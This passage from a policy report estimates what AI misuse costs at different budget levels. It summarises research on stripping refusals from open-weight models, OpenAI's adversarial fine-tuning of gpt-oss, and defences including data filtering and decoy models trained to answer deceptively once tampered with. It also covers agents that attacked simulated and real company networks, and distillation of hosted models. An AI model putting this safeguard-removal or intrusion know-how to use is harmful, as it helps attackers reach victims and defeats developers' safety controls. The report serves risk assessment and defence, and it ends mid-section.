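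Puri then estimated how much hardware a harmful campaign would need, using past cases to set the scale. One was an email fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015. Another was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about Brexit in two weeks. The others were telephone scams that used cloned voices, and blackmail with fake nude images. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, measured how much computing each piece took on the V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions widely. Ten V100s were enough for each campaign, even at the highest estimate. Puri says they would cost "mere thousands of dollars" second-hand, which puts them in tier 2.

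A rough check supports this result. At 40 tokens each, 65,000 posts come to 2.6 million tokens, which the laptop described above could generate in about a day. The laptop would need about four days for the top of Puri's range, 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. Cloned voices are more demanding because each reply has to arrive within a second or two.

But the simulation measures only computing costs, not whether a campaign would succeed. The email fraud scenario assumes the attacker already controls company email accounts, and getting into those may well be the hardest part. The estimate for the tweets leaves out the cost of 13,000 accounts. Puri measured text generation with two small models from 2023, and nobody tested whether their output would fool anyone. The paper acknowledges that models under 30 billion parameters may not yet be good enough for these campaigns, but it cites experiments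 in which small models handled parts of the work well. In one, models as small as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive on politics than a human control group.

The computing estimate matters most for policy, because a limit on chips strict enough to prevent the 65,000 posts would also block ordinary biomedical research, such as predicting protein structures. Writing the posts with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^16 operations, at two per parameter per token. Puri estimates that predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18.

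### Removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals has been cheap since researchers first measured the cost. In 2023, Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than 20 cents, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. They changed that hosted model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but they showed the same weakness in Meta's open-weight Llama 2. The same year, Lermen and colleagues reported removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat 70B, the largest model in that family, for under $200.

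Newer models have not done much better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, five of which had special defences. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

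The condition about general ability matters because tampering can make a model much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition and optimized only for compliance, one model's accuracy on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model this degraded may comply with every request but be of little use.

Most of the 21 models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by current standards. In early checks, larger models were no more resistant. Under the same attack, Llama 3 scored 0.93 with 70 billion parameters and 0.83 with 8 billion. I have seen no comparable measurements for models the size of Kimi K3, which would require more expensive hardware to tamper with.

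Most actors don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. Russinovich reports that altered copies without refusals appear within days of essentially every popular release. The fixed cost of removing refusals (F in the first section's cost formula) is then close to zero for everyone except the person who did it first. Unlike a shared jailbreak, an altered copy never stops working. But the person downloading it has to trust a stranger's work, and may not notice if the changes have made the model worse.

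How much an actor gains by removing a model's refusals depends on what the model already knows. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimated a model's usable dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge by the share of dangerous requests it agreed to answer. In two families of models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, removing safeguards raised this estimate more for larger models. Very small models have little dangerous knowledge for refusals to protect, while large models have more, and their refusals are just as easy to remove. The test uses harmless multiple-choice questions as a proxy, so it doesn't measure how much practical help the larger models would give.

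### Adding ability: OpenAI's attack on its own model

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at something harmful, but this is much harder. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough public attempt, in which OpenAI tried to make its own gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to publish the weights.

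OpenAI imagined an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, strong technical skills, good training software and the ability to collect specialist data. This adversary could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on it. In this report's terms, that is a well-staffed tier 3 actor. OpenAI simulated the adversary's training with its own reinforcement learning system, in which a model attempts tasks and the training reinforces behavior that scores well.

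The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero and its general abilities held up. It then made two specialised versions:

- **Biology.** This version trained with a web browser on public and private sets of biology questions, along with exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures. The team tested it on four of OpenAI's own tests and four from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks.
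- **Cybersecurity.** This version trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which are puzzles where the solver has to break into a deliberately flawed system. Its tests were harder challenges that it had not seen and five simulated computer networks.

The team compared the altered gpt-oss with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If the altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, it would presumably be below that level too.

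In biology, the training made a clear difference. On long written questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. But it fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had built training data for that task. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

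In cybersecurity, scores on the hardest challenges rose only slightly after the training, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the original gpt-oss never refused these tasks. The browser helped the altered model make progress only 4% of the time, and several other methods of improving performance added at most four percentage points.

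Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models already offered, without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI published the weights.

The conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, though OpenAI was judging its own product. If anything, the comparison exaggerated what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give the rival open models the same malicious training. But a patient adversary might have got further, because the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

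The study's bigger problem is its age. None of the models it tested could complete its simulated networks, but the hosted models of late 2026 can complete a far harder one. Its cyber result is therefore weak evidence of what an open model as strong as those hosted models would do. Anyone relying on the study today would need to repeat it on a current open model.

### The ceiling, and then the experts

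The failed cyber training suggests that the main bottleneck on this route is the ability of the best open model available. Wallace and colleagues found that most of the model's failures had little to do with cybersecurity. It managed time badly, used tools poorly and abandoned promising approaches too early. Specialist training did not fix these weaknesses, even with OpenAI's engineers and a generous budget. An actor with $1 million will often gain more by waiting for a better open model than by fine-tuning the current one, especially since open models trail closed ones by only some months.

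After that, the bottleneck is expert data. Someone has to write the training tasks and know the right answers, and Wallace and colleagues note that some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Checking progress also takes experts. For one test, people with doctorates and laboratory experience wrote out procedures from their own work that weren't available online, and twelve other experts answered the test's questions to set a human baseline.

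Training results are easier to check in cybersecurity than in biology, because a computer can test automatically whether a challenge has been solved. In biology the final check may be a laboratory experiment. An actor without biology expertise therefore can't tell whether the training has worked, while one with that expertise needs the model less. Training on a stronger model's answers can supply some of the data the actor lacks.

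### Making safeguards survive

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, mostly without success. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven such defences and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. They also tested a protected model published by the inventors of TAR, one of these defences. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it scored about 18% on the general test instead of 45%.

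Some of these defences help against weak attacks. After careful adjustment, one defence cut the harmfulness score following a weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. That could help honest developers, who often damage a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for something else. A determined attacker would use the full-strength attack, against which the same defence failed.

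A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions used a small classifier to decide which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than models trained on unfiltered data, and performed just as well on unrelated ones.

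The filtered models' ignorance also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. However, that attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at the rental price assumed above. A tier 2 actor could afford hundreds of times as much computing. They might run short of suitable text before money, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

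Filtering training data has to be thorough to work. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the same cuts. Half of a large biology dataset may still be enough to learn from.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by training a model against the unwanted knowledge during its original training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. At 1 billion parameters, this model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an ordinary model as a model protected only by filtering did. Nobody has shown that this multiple would hold for an attack on a larger model. If it did, a $100 attack would instead cost $2,000, which is beyond tier 1 but well within tier 2.

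A user can also get around filtering by supplying the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. Adding a second defence prevented this, but no combination of defences they tested withstood further training and supplied text used together. They point out that someone who has found the right text could also read it, so the model may add little. Filtering does not help against fraud or propaganda, which rely on ordinary writing skills that no developer would remove.

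Russinovich used deception as a defence, training models to behave normally as released but give fluent, wrong answers to dangerous requests once someone removes their refusals. The method worked on seven of the eight models tested. In those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence.

This exploits the actor's difficulty in checking answers. Suppose testing one answer costs $5,000 in laboratory time. If 20% of answers are fatally flawed, the expected cost of finding a good one is 5,000/0.8 = $6,250. If 70% are flawed, it is 5,000/0.3, or about $16,700, and each failure also takes time and risks attracting attention. The actor doesn't know which answers to trust, so spending money on the model helps little.

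With extra effort but no outside knowledge, Russinovich could still get past the defence and recover a fully usable answer for 8.3% of the prompts tested on one model, and much more often on some others. With a reliable way to check each part of an answer, the figure for the first model rose to 41.7%. The defence does not help if an undefended copy of the model is already public, or if someone jailbreaks the released version without altering it. Wrong answers about hazardous substances can also be dangerous, and Russinovich says that safe deployment would need tighter control over what the decoys contain.

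Because these safeguards are unreliable, the decision to release a model and the tests that inform it matter more. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open models with the safeguards removed. A test that leaves the refusals in place measures only how the model responds to people who haven't modified it, which matters little when users can modify it. The gpt-oss study is a better example to follow, although Zhang calls the field of testing methodologically immature and often opaque. A developer who spends a few million dollars on such a study can act on the results only once, when deciding whether to release the model.

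### Whether to release at all

Publishing weights benefits legitimate users. Chan and colleagues point to researchers who need to fine-tune models to understand them, and to speakers of minority languages whom a large developer has little reason to serve. Much of the evidence in this section exists only because outsiders could examine and modify open models. Developers could give selected researchers private access to closed models, but the developers would then decide who could scrutinize them.

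Open models can also help defenders. A hospital or bank could use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to another company. But attackers get an open model on the same day as defenders, who need time to repair the flaws they find. Hosted programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, unlike open releases, can give defenders a head start.

Gomes argues that open weights make governments more independent. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips that AI needs, so most governments depend on foreign companies for any model they can't download. Open weights let them adapt a model and keep their citizens' data in the country. This is a strong argument for having good open models but a weaker one for publishing the most dangerous capabilities, because a ministry that wants to translate documents or answer letters from the public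 does not need a model that can break into computer networks.

Those who favour restriction stress that release is permanent, so a developer who underestimates a model's dangers cannot correct the mistake. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose releasing models in tiers and keeping the weights of the strongest private until there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. That puts the burden of proof on the developer, and in a young field with poor tests it could keep harmless models closed for a long time.

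Gomes mainly objects that restriction drives users to places where nobody monitors them. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but not that misuse rises when a developer keeps its weights private. Smugglers also charge a premium, and restrictions are partly meant to raise the price. Gomes would rather build controls into the chips. That might work for new data centres, but Puri's ten second-hand V100s would have no such controls.

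Gomes also argues that withholding weights misses the real weakness, because Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from a hosted model too. But OpenAI could screen the training data that customers send to its fine-tuning service, or close the service. A developer can do neither once other people have downloaded the weights.

Withholding a model that is more capable than any open one matters, because its release would give every actor who relies on open-weight models something they could not have had before. Withholding a weaker model achieves little, because another developer has already published a better one, and it mostly hurts honest users.

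Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide a large total increase in risk. If ten successive releases each add three points on a test of dangerous knowledge, every one can pass as a small addition, but together they add thirty. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. That would require a fixed limit, which the industry has not agreed on. Özcan and colleagues observe that a model one company considers too dangerous to release openly can come from another company with hardly any testing.

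## Agents: what spending on longer and repeated runs buys

### How an agent is built

An agent costs more than a single answer because it may call the model hundreds of times on one task. Software called the harness gives the model a goal and tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model replies with an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, tokens or money.

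A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness also has to manage the agent's memory. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the harness replaced the older part of an agent's record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Many harnesses also include a checker, which tests the agent's work (by running the code it wrote, for example) and signals whether it should try again.

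A badly configured harness can understate a model's ability. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on a defender's task of reading a report about an intrusion and writing a rule to detect it. The benchmark normally cuts an agent off after 70 messages and scores the task as zero, even if the agent got parts of it right. DeepSeek-v4-flash, an open-weight model, hit this limit on 12 of the 50 tasks. With a higher limit it finished them all, and its score rose from 0.51 to about 0.62 out of 1.

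The higher limit also changed which models looked worth paying for. GLM-5.3-flash, another open-weight model, scored 0.74 for about $2 of model calls, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 for $50. A second run of the GLM model scored 0.70, so the two are probably about equal in ability. These results are for defensive work, and cheap open models may do worse at attack.

### Longer runs

How much an agent gains from a higher token limit depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens on very hard mathematics problems, the average score rose by about 12 percentage points, although they used only twelve problems. On a medical benchmark, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added less than half a point.

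In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that, as a rough rule, the tokens an agent needs for cybersecurity and software tasks rise almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week's work billions. At an assumed average price of $3 per million tokens, the one-minute task costs about a cent, the hour-long task a few dollars or more, and the week's work thousands of dollars. Tier 1 actors can therefore afford agents for jobs that would take a person several hours, while jobs of a week or more need a tier 2 budget.

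Longer runs also bring diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), written with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full allowance, short runs would take 2/0.05 = 40 million tokens per success and long runs 50/0.3, or about 167 million. An actor who can retry freely should therefore prefer short runs, provided short runs can solve the task at all, but a long run is worth the extra money if there is only one chance.

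Some tasks can't be done in short runs. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. AISI and Irregular find that raising the limit therefore lowers the cost per success at first, then increases it once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

### When another try helps

If a run succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five runs raise a 50% chance of success to 97%, but a 1% chance to only about 5%. Repetition therefore solves most moderately hard tasks quickly, then makes slow progress on the rest.

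The newest models also benefit less from repeated runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same number of tokens in total. On all five benchmarks where they tried this, later models gained less from the split than earlier ones, and a few did worse on the mathematics problems with ten runs than with one.

Someone also has to recognise the successful run. On a test of expert knowledge, letting agents submit further answers added 25 points to their score if the harness indicated when they were right, and 9 points if it didn't. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, and a user without the answer key would not know which to keep. On the medical benchmark, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

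Cybersecurity suits agents because it is usually easy to tell whether an attempt worked, such as whether a program opened a locked file. But an agent can try again only if its earlier actions left nothing permanent behind, so Wei, in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, limits repeated tries to settings where that is true. An attacker who has copied a program to their own computer can study it for as long as they like, while a login page that locks the account after several failures allows only a few guesses.

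Wei's team at Princeton measured what a small budget buys when both conditions hold. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, took an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters and gave it 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high school students. It solved 58% of them on average in a single try. They then tried five ways of improving the agent, with no help from a person or a stronger model:

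- making more tries
- allowing more steps in each try
- having the model rewrite its instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The best method was rewriting the agent's instructions, which kept it from retrying approaches that had already failed. With eight hours on one H100 chip, which cost less than $36, this method raised the score by more than 40% of its starting value, to above 81%.

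Part of this gain comes from how Wei and colleagues counted successes. The 58% is for one try, while the higher figure counts a puzzle as solved if any of several tries worked. That is fair for a puzzle that anyone can restart, but not for a company's live network. Training and workflow redesign can help even when the attacker gets only one chance, but they used more compute and gained less within the $36. The puzzles were also easy and few, so the 40% won't carry over to harder targets. AISI's work on much stronger models supports the general finding that a test with one short try understates what an agent can do.

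### A simulated company network

An attack on a company joins many steps together, unlike puzzles, which test one skill at a time. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an agent must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had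 completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first network in 3 of 10. By July no model AISI had tested had completed the first network with a limit below 30 million tokens, so ten runs of 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed to complete it.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% interval), and six in ten with 26% to 88%. The improvement between April and May on that network could therefore be luck, though the results on the second network make that less likely. GPT-6.2 Astra has since gone further and completed AISI's hardest test.

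The Last Ones was also a much easier target than a well-run company's network. The agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agent was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has a way in, but cannot say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

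### What a success costs

For example, a run that uses 100 million tokens at an average of $3 per million costs $300. If 30% of runs succeed, the expected cost of a success is $300/0.3 = $1,000, the top of tier 1. Given the uncertainty in AISI's ten attempts, the figure could be between about $460 and $4,500.

An average of $3 per million tokens is plausible even for the most expensive models. An agent rereads its record at every step, so most of its tokens are input that the provider has already processed and usually charges less for. In Garg and colleagues' tests, such tokens made up more than 80% of the total for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. If 80% of the tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, 18% are new input and 2% are output, the average at Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens is $2.88.

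Actual costs can be much lower than $300 per attempt, which is closer to a cautious estimate than a typical bill. When AISI ran its shorter cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, partly because many runs end before they reach the limit.

Harder problems cost far more to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-6 Astra the 68 mathematics problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours for each. The model solved two, for at most $10,200 per solution. Across all attempts, with no such limit, it reportedly solved five for more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. Spending more than ten times as much yielded only three more solutions, even though mathematicians can restart a problem as often as they like and nobody tries to stop them.

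An attacker on a live network also risks losing access with each failure. Suppose that a run succeeds with probability p, and that a failed run alerts the defenders with probability q, after which they shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these things happens, the chance of success is:

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the attacker's chance of success is 46%. The attempt ends in success or detection after about 1.5 runs on average, at a cost of about $460. A budget of $10 million would not improve the attacker's chance, because a detected failure ends the attempt however much money is left. If defenders notice only one failure in ten, the chance rises to 81%.

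A criminal who is willing to rob any company can move on to another target after a failure, but a spy who wants one ministry's files can't. If the criminal already had a foothold in 100 networks as weak as AISI's, the same figures would give 30 successes for $30,000, excluding the work of getting those footholds.

### Cheap candidates, expensive findings

Agents are well suited to searching software for unknown flaws because they can read code all day, and an attacker can often test ideas on a private copy. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that people overestimate how much this lowers the cost of an attack because they treat several different products as one. An agent first produces a candidate, which is a suspected flaw. Somebody must then confirm that the flaw is real, work out whether anyone could exploit it, and either fix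 it or build an exploit that works reliably against a real target.

In their model, the cost of a confirmed flaw is the cost of generating and checking all the candidates, divided by the number that turn out to be real. For a single candidate that gives:

cost per confirmed flaw = (g + v)/s

The average cost of a confirmed flaw is (g + v)/s, where g is the cost of generating a candidate, v is the cost of checking it, and s is the share of candidates that are real flaws. With invented figures of $10 to generate, $200 to check (two hours of an expert's time) and 5% real, a confirmed flaw costs $210/0.05 = $4,200. Free generation would lower that only to $4,000, while halving the checking time would lower it to $2,200.

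The attacker then has to find out which flaws are usable. If that costs another $2,000 per confirmed flaw and one in five is usable, each usable flaw costs (4,200 + 2,000)/0.2 = $31,000. A usable flaw may still fail on the target's version of the software, or work only in combination with others. Prices for finished attacks indicate how much this last stage can be worth. In 2024 a broker publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for working attacks on iPhones and up to $3 million for attacks on Chrome. Those offers are for reliable and exclusive access, and Pesoli and colleagues warn that cheap candidate flaws do not imply that such prices will collapse.

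Agents can also do some of the checking, which lowers v. Mozilla connected Mythos to a system that generated tests, ran them in parallel and removed duplicates. Mozilla credits the model with finding 271 bugs that were fixed in one version of Firefox, 180 of them serious. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. Few organisations could handle that many, and volunteers who maintain free software can receive machine-written reports much faster than they can read them.

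Defenders have to spend more in total than attackers, because they must repair every serious flaw and deliver the repairs to users, while an attacker may need only one flaw. But defenders can test openly on their own systems, and an attacker's discovery loses its value if they fix the same flaw first. Which side gains more will depend largely on how quickly organisations can review and install fixes.

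Many attackers don't need new software flaws. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 study of data breaches, in which attackers got in by misusing login details in 22% of cases, by exploiting software flaws in 20% and by phishing in 16%. A criminal who can get a password has little reason to spend even $4,200 on a flaw.

### Who ran the real operations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by a state, in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that this way of working had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. The table shows how AI and people divided the work in four of these operations.

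| Operation | Scale | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to Russia | More than 20 organisations targeted | Agents ran most stages; a person stepped in mainly to refine their instructions |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Agents did research and reconnaissance around the clock; people worked on development, results and some intrusions |
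| Criminals breaching a software company | Data from about 200 of its customers | Agents did nearly all the work |
| French-speaking activist | European political parties, media, think tanks and their software providers targeted | One person directed agents that managed other agents |

The cases support the claim that an operation now needs fewer people, but not Anthropic's broader conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic links the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a long-established espionage operation. One operator in the Chinese-speaking group had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations. The activist had developed a new way of breaking into websites, although with Claude's help. These people knew what to ask for and could probably tell when an answer was wrong.

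The criminals are better evidence for Anthropic's claim. They often gave an agent a general goal and let it work out the details, and Anthropic says they may not have understood the systems they were robbing. An agent can make up for missing technical knowledge, but it may not make its user more careful. These criminals were careless, and one exposed his own server and the login details for several of his tools.

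Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which sells the models and chose the cases. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the company's figures without adding an outside check. Microsoft had published its own account in July of one technique the Russian group used, which makes it more likely that the campaign took place as described but doesn't establish how much of the work the AI did. Nobody has compared these attackers with similar ones who had no AI, so the claim that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier rests on expert judgement.

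Some sceptics also think that Anthropic exaggerates its models' abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their observation that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, as are AISI's April and May results for the two models. It is still cause for concern, because it means that at least two companies could build a model able to take over a weakly defended network. Open-weight models may follow. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in AISI's cyber tests, and by July 2026 the gap had narrowed, although AISI would not predict whether they would match the latest jump.

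### What holds back tiers 2 and 3

At $300 a run, a tier 2 budget pays for about 330 long runs and a tier 3 budget for about 33,000. With that many runs, computing power rarely limits an actor. The bottlenecks are checking the results, knowing the target and staying hidden.

The actor needs people to check any output that a machine can't. If an expert needs half an hour to judge the output of each run, checking 33,000 runs takes about 16,500 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. The actor can hire several experts, but each one costs money and might tell others about the operation. A second model can do some of the checking, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. The Chinese-speaking group's research produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month, and the group still had to test them on its own copies of the products. Actors who want something a computer can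 verify, such as a working login, avoid most of this work.

Knowledge of the target matters most when the attacker has one chance. Wei and colleagues point out that such an attacker has to practise elsewhere first, ideally on a copy of the target. Making a good copy requires knowing which software the organisation runs, how it configures that software and who watches the alarms. Agents can collect much of the public information, but learning internal details usually requires access the attacker doesn't yet have. AISI's test skipped this stage by starting the agent inside the network.

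An operation gets harder to keep secret as it grows. Each extra target may notice something and warn the others, and long runs on a hosted model give the provider more time to close the account or cancel a stolen key. An actor can avoid the provider by running an open-weight model, but the victim can still see what the agents do on its network.

Defenders can therefore raise the cost of an attack by making failed attempts visible. Locking accounts after repeated failures, planting decoy files that no employee would open, and having someone respond to alerts at night all increase q in the formula above. Many organisations would have to improve their monitoring first. When AISI had agents attack a test copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the live version, one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the activity. In an organisation that relied on that product alone,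 q could be close to zero, and an attacker could keep trying until the budget ran out.

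## Distillation: training on another model's answers

An actor who needs a better model than any they can download but can't afford to train one from scratch can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The method also works on a competitor's model without the owner's consent, because it requires only the model's answers.

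### How the student learns

The distiller gathers prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, and sends them to the teacher. Software then removes duplicate answers, wrong solutions and code that fails its tests. The rest becomes training data for the student.

In training, the student reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training adjusts the student's weights so that the teacher's actual next token becomes more probable. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T are the probabilities that the student gives to the T tokens of the teacher's answer, the training minimises:

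loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

When the student assigns the teacher's token a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is about 0.11; at a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Developers train language models on ordinary text with the same formula, so anyone who can fine-tune a model already has the software for distillation.

Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the technique in 2015 (Fudan University, *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation*, 2026). In its original form, the student model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry much more information than the single token the teacher chose. Someone distilling a hosted model usually sees only the text, so the student learns less from each answer and needs more of them.

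A teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses. In grading, the student attempts a task, the teacher scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. The student learns from its own attempts without having to copy the teacher's wording.

### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

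Leading models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose the answer to a mathematics problem is 204. A student model trained only on "204" has a few tokens to learn from, and it can reduce its loss by memorising the number. The teacher's reasoning might be 5,000 tokens long and include the choice of method, the intermediate results, and the mistakes that the teacher corrected. The student can learn from every step, and many of the steps are useful on other problems.

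Developers therefore try to hide this reasoning from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. Most of the campaigns described below tried to extract it.

Distillation is much worse at transferring knowledge. A few thousand worked solutions can teach a student model already trained on the mathematics to work through problems more thoroughly, but they can't supply all the facts that the teacher absorbed in training. The student also learns little about situations that the prompts don't cover, and it picks up any teacher mistakes that the filter missed. The Fudan memo adds that a network's answers don't transfer its design or efficiency, and that frontier training increasingly relies on letting a model act and learn from the results. The Straits Times'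 *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November 2026, says that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced computing.

The teacher's safeguards are also unlikely to survive, because a distiller has good reason to delete refusals from the training data. Anthropic says that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contained little about either subject. That is plausible, because better general reasoning helps in any field, but Anthropic gives no figures. If Anthropic is right, the teacher's developer cannot keep a student model from gaining dangerous capabilities just by blocking questions about those subjects.

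### The $20 student

The best-known cheap example is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025). It used a Google model to write out reasoning for a pool of 59,000 questions, kept 1,000 of the results, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba on them. The training took the equivalent of about 7 hours on one H100 chip, which costs roughly $20 at $3 an hour. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics.

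The $20 is a marginal cost that covers only the last step. Alibaba had already trained the base model, without which training on the 1,000 examples would have achieved almost nothing, and Google had trained the teacher. Somebody also had to collect the 59,000 questions and choose which to keep. Choosing them took skill, since 1,000 examples picked at random from the same pool produced a weaker student. The price also leaves out the researchers' salaries and any failed experiments.

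The Straits Times describes a similar project from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a cheaper model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages for training a larger Alibaba model. At 5,000 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, the answers they kept would have cost about $625. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query. A distiller can train any number of student models on an answer after paying for it once.

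### What Anthropic alleges

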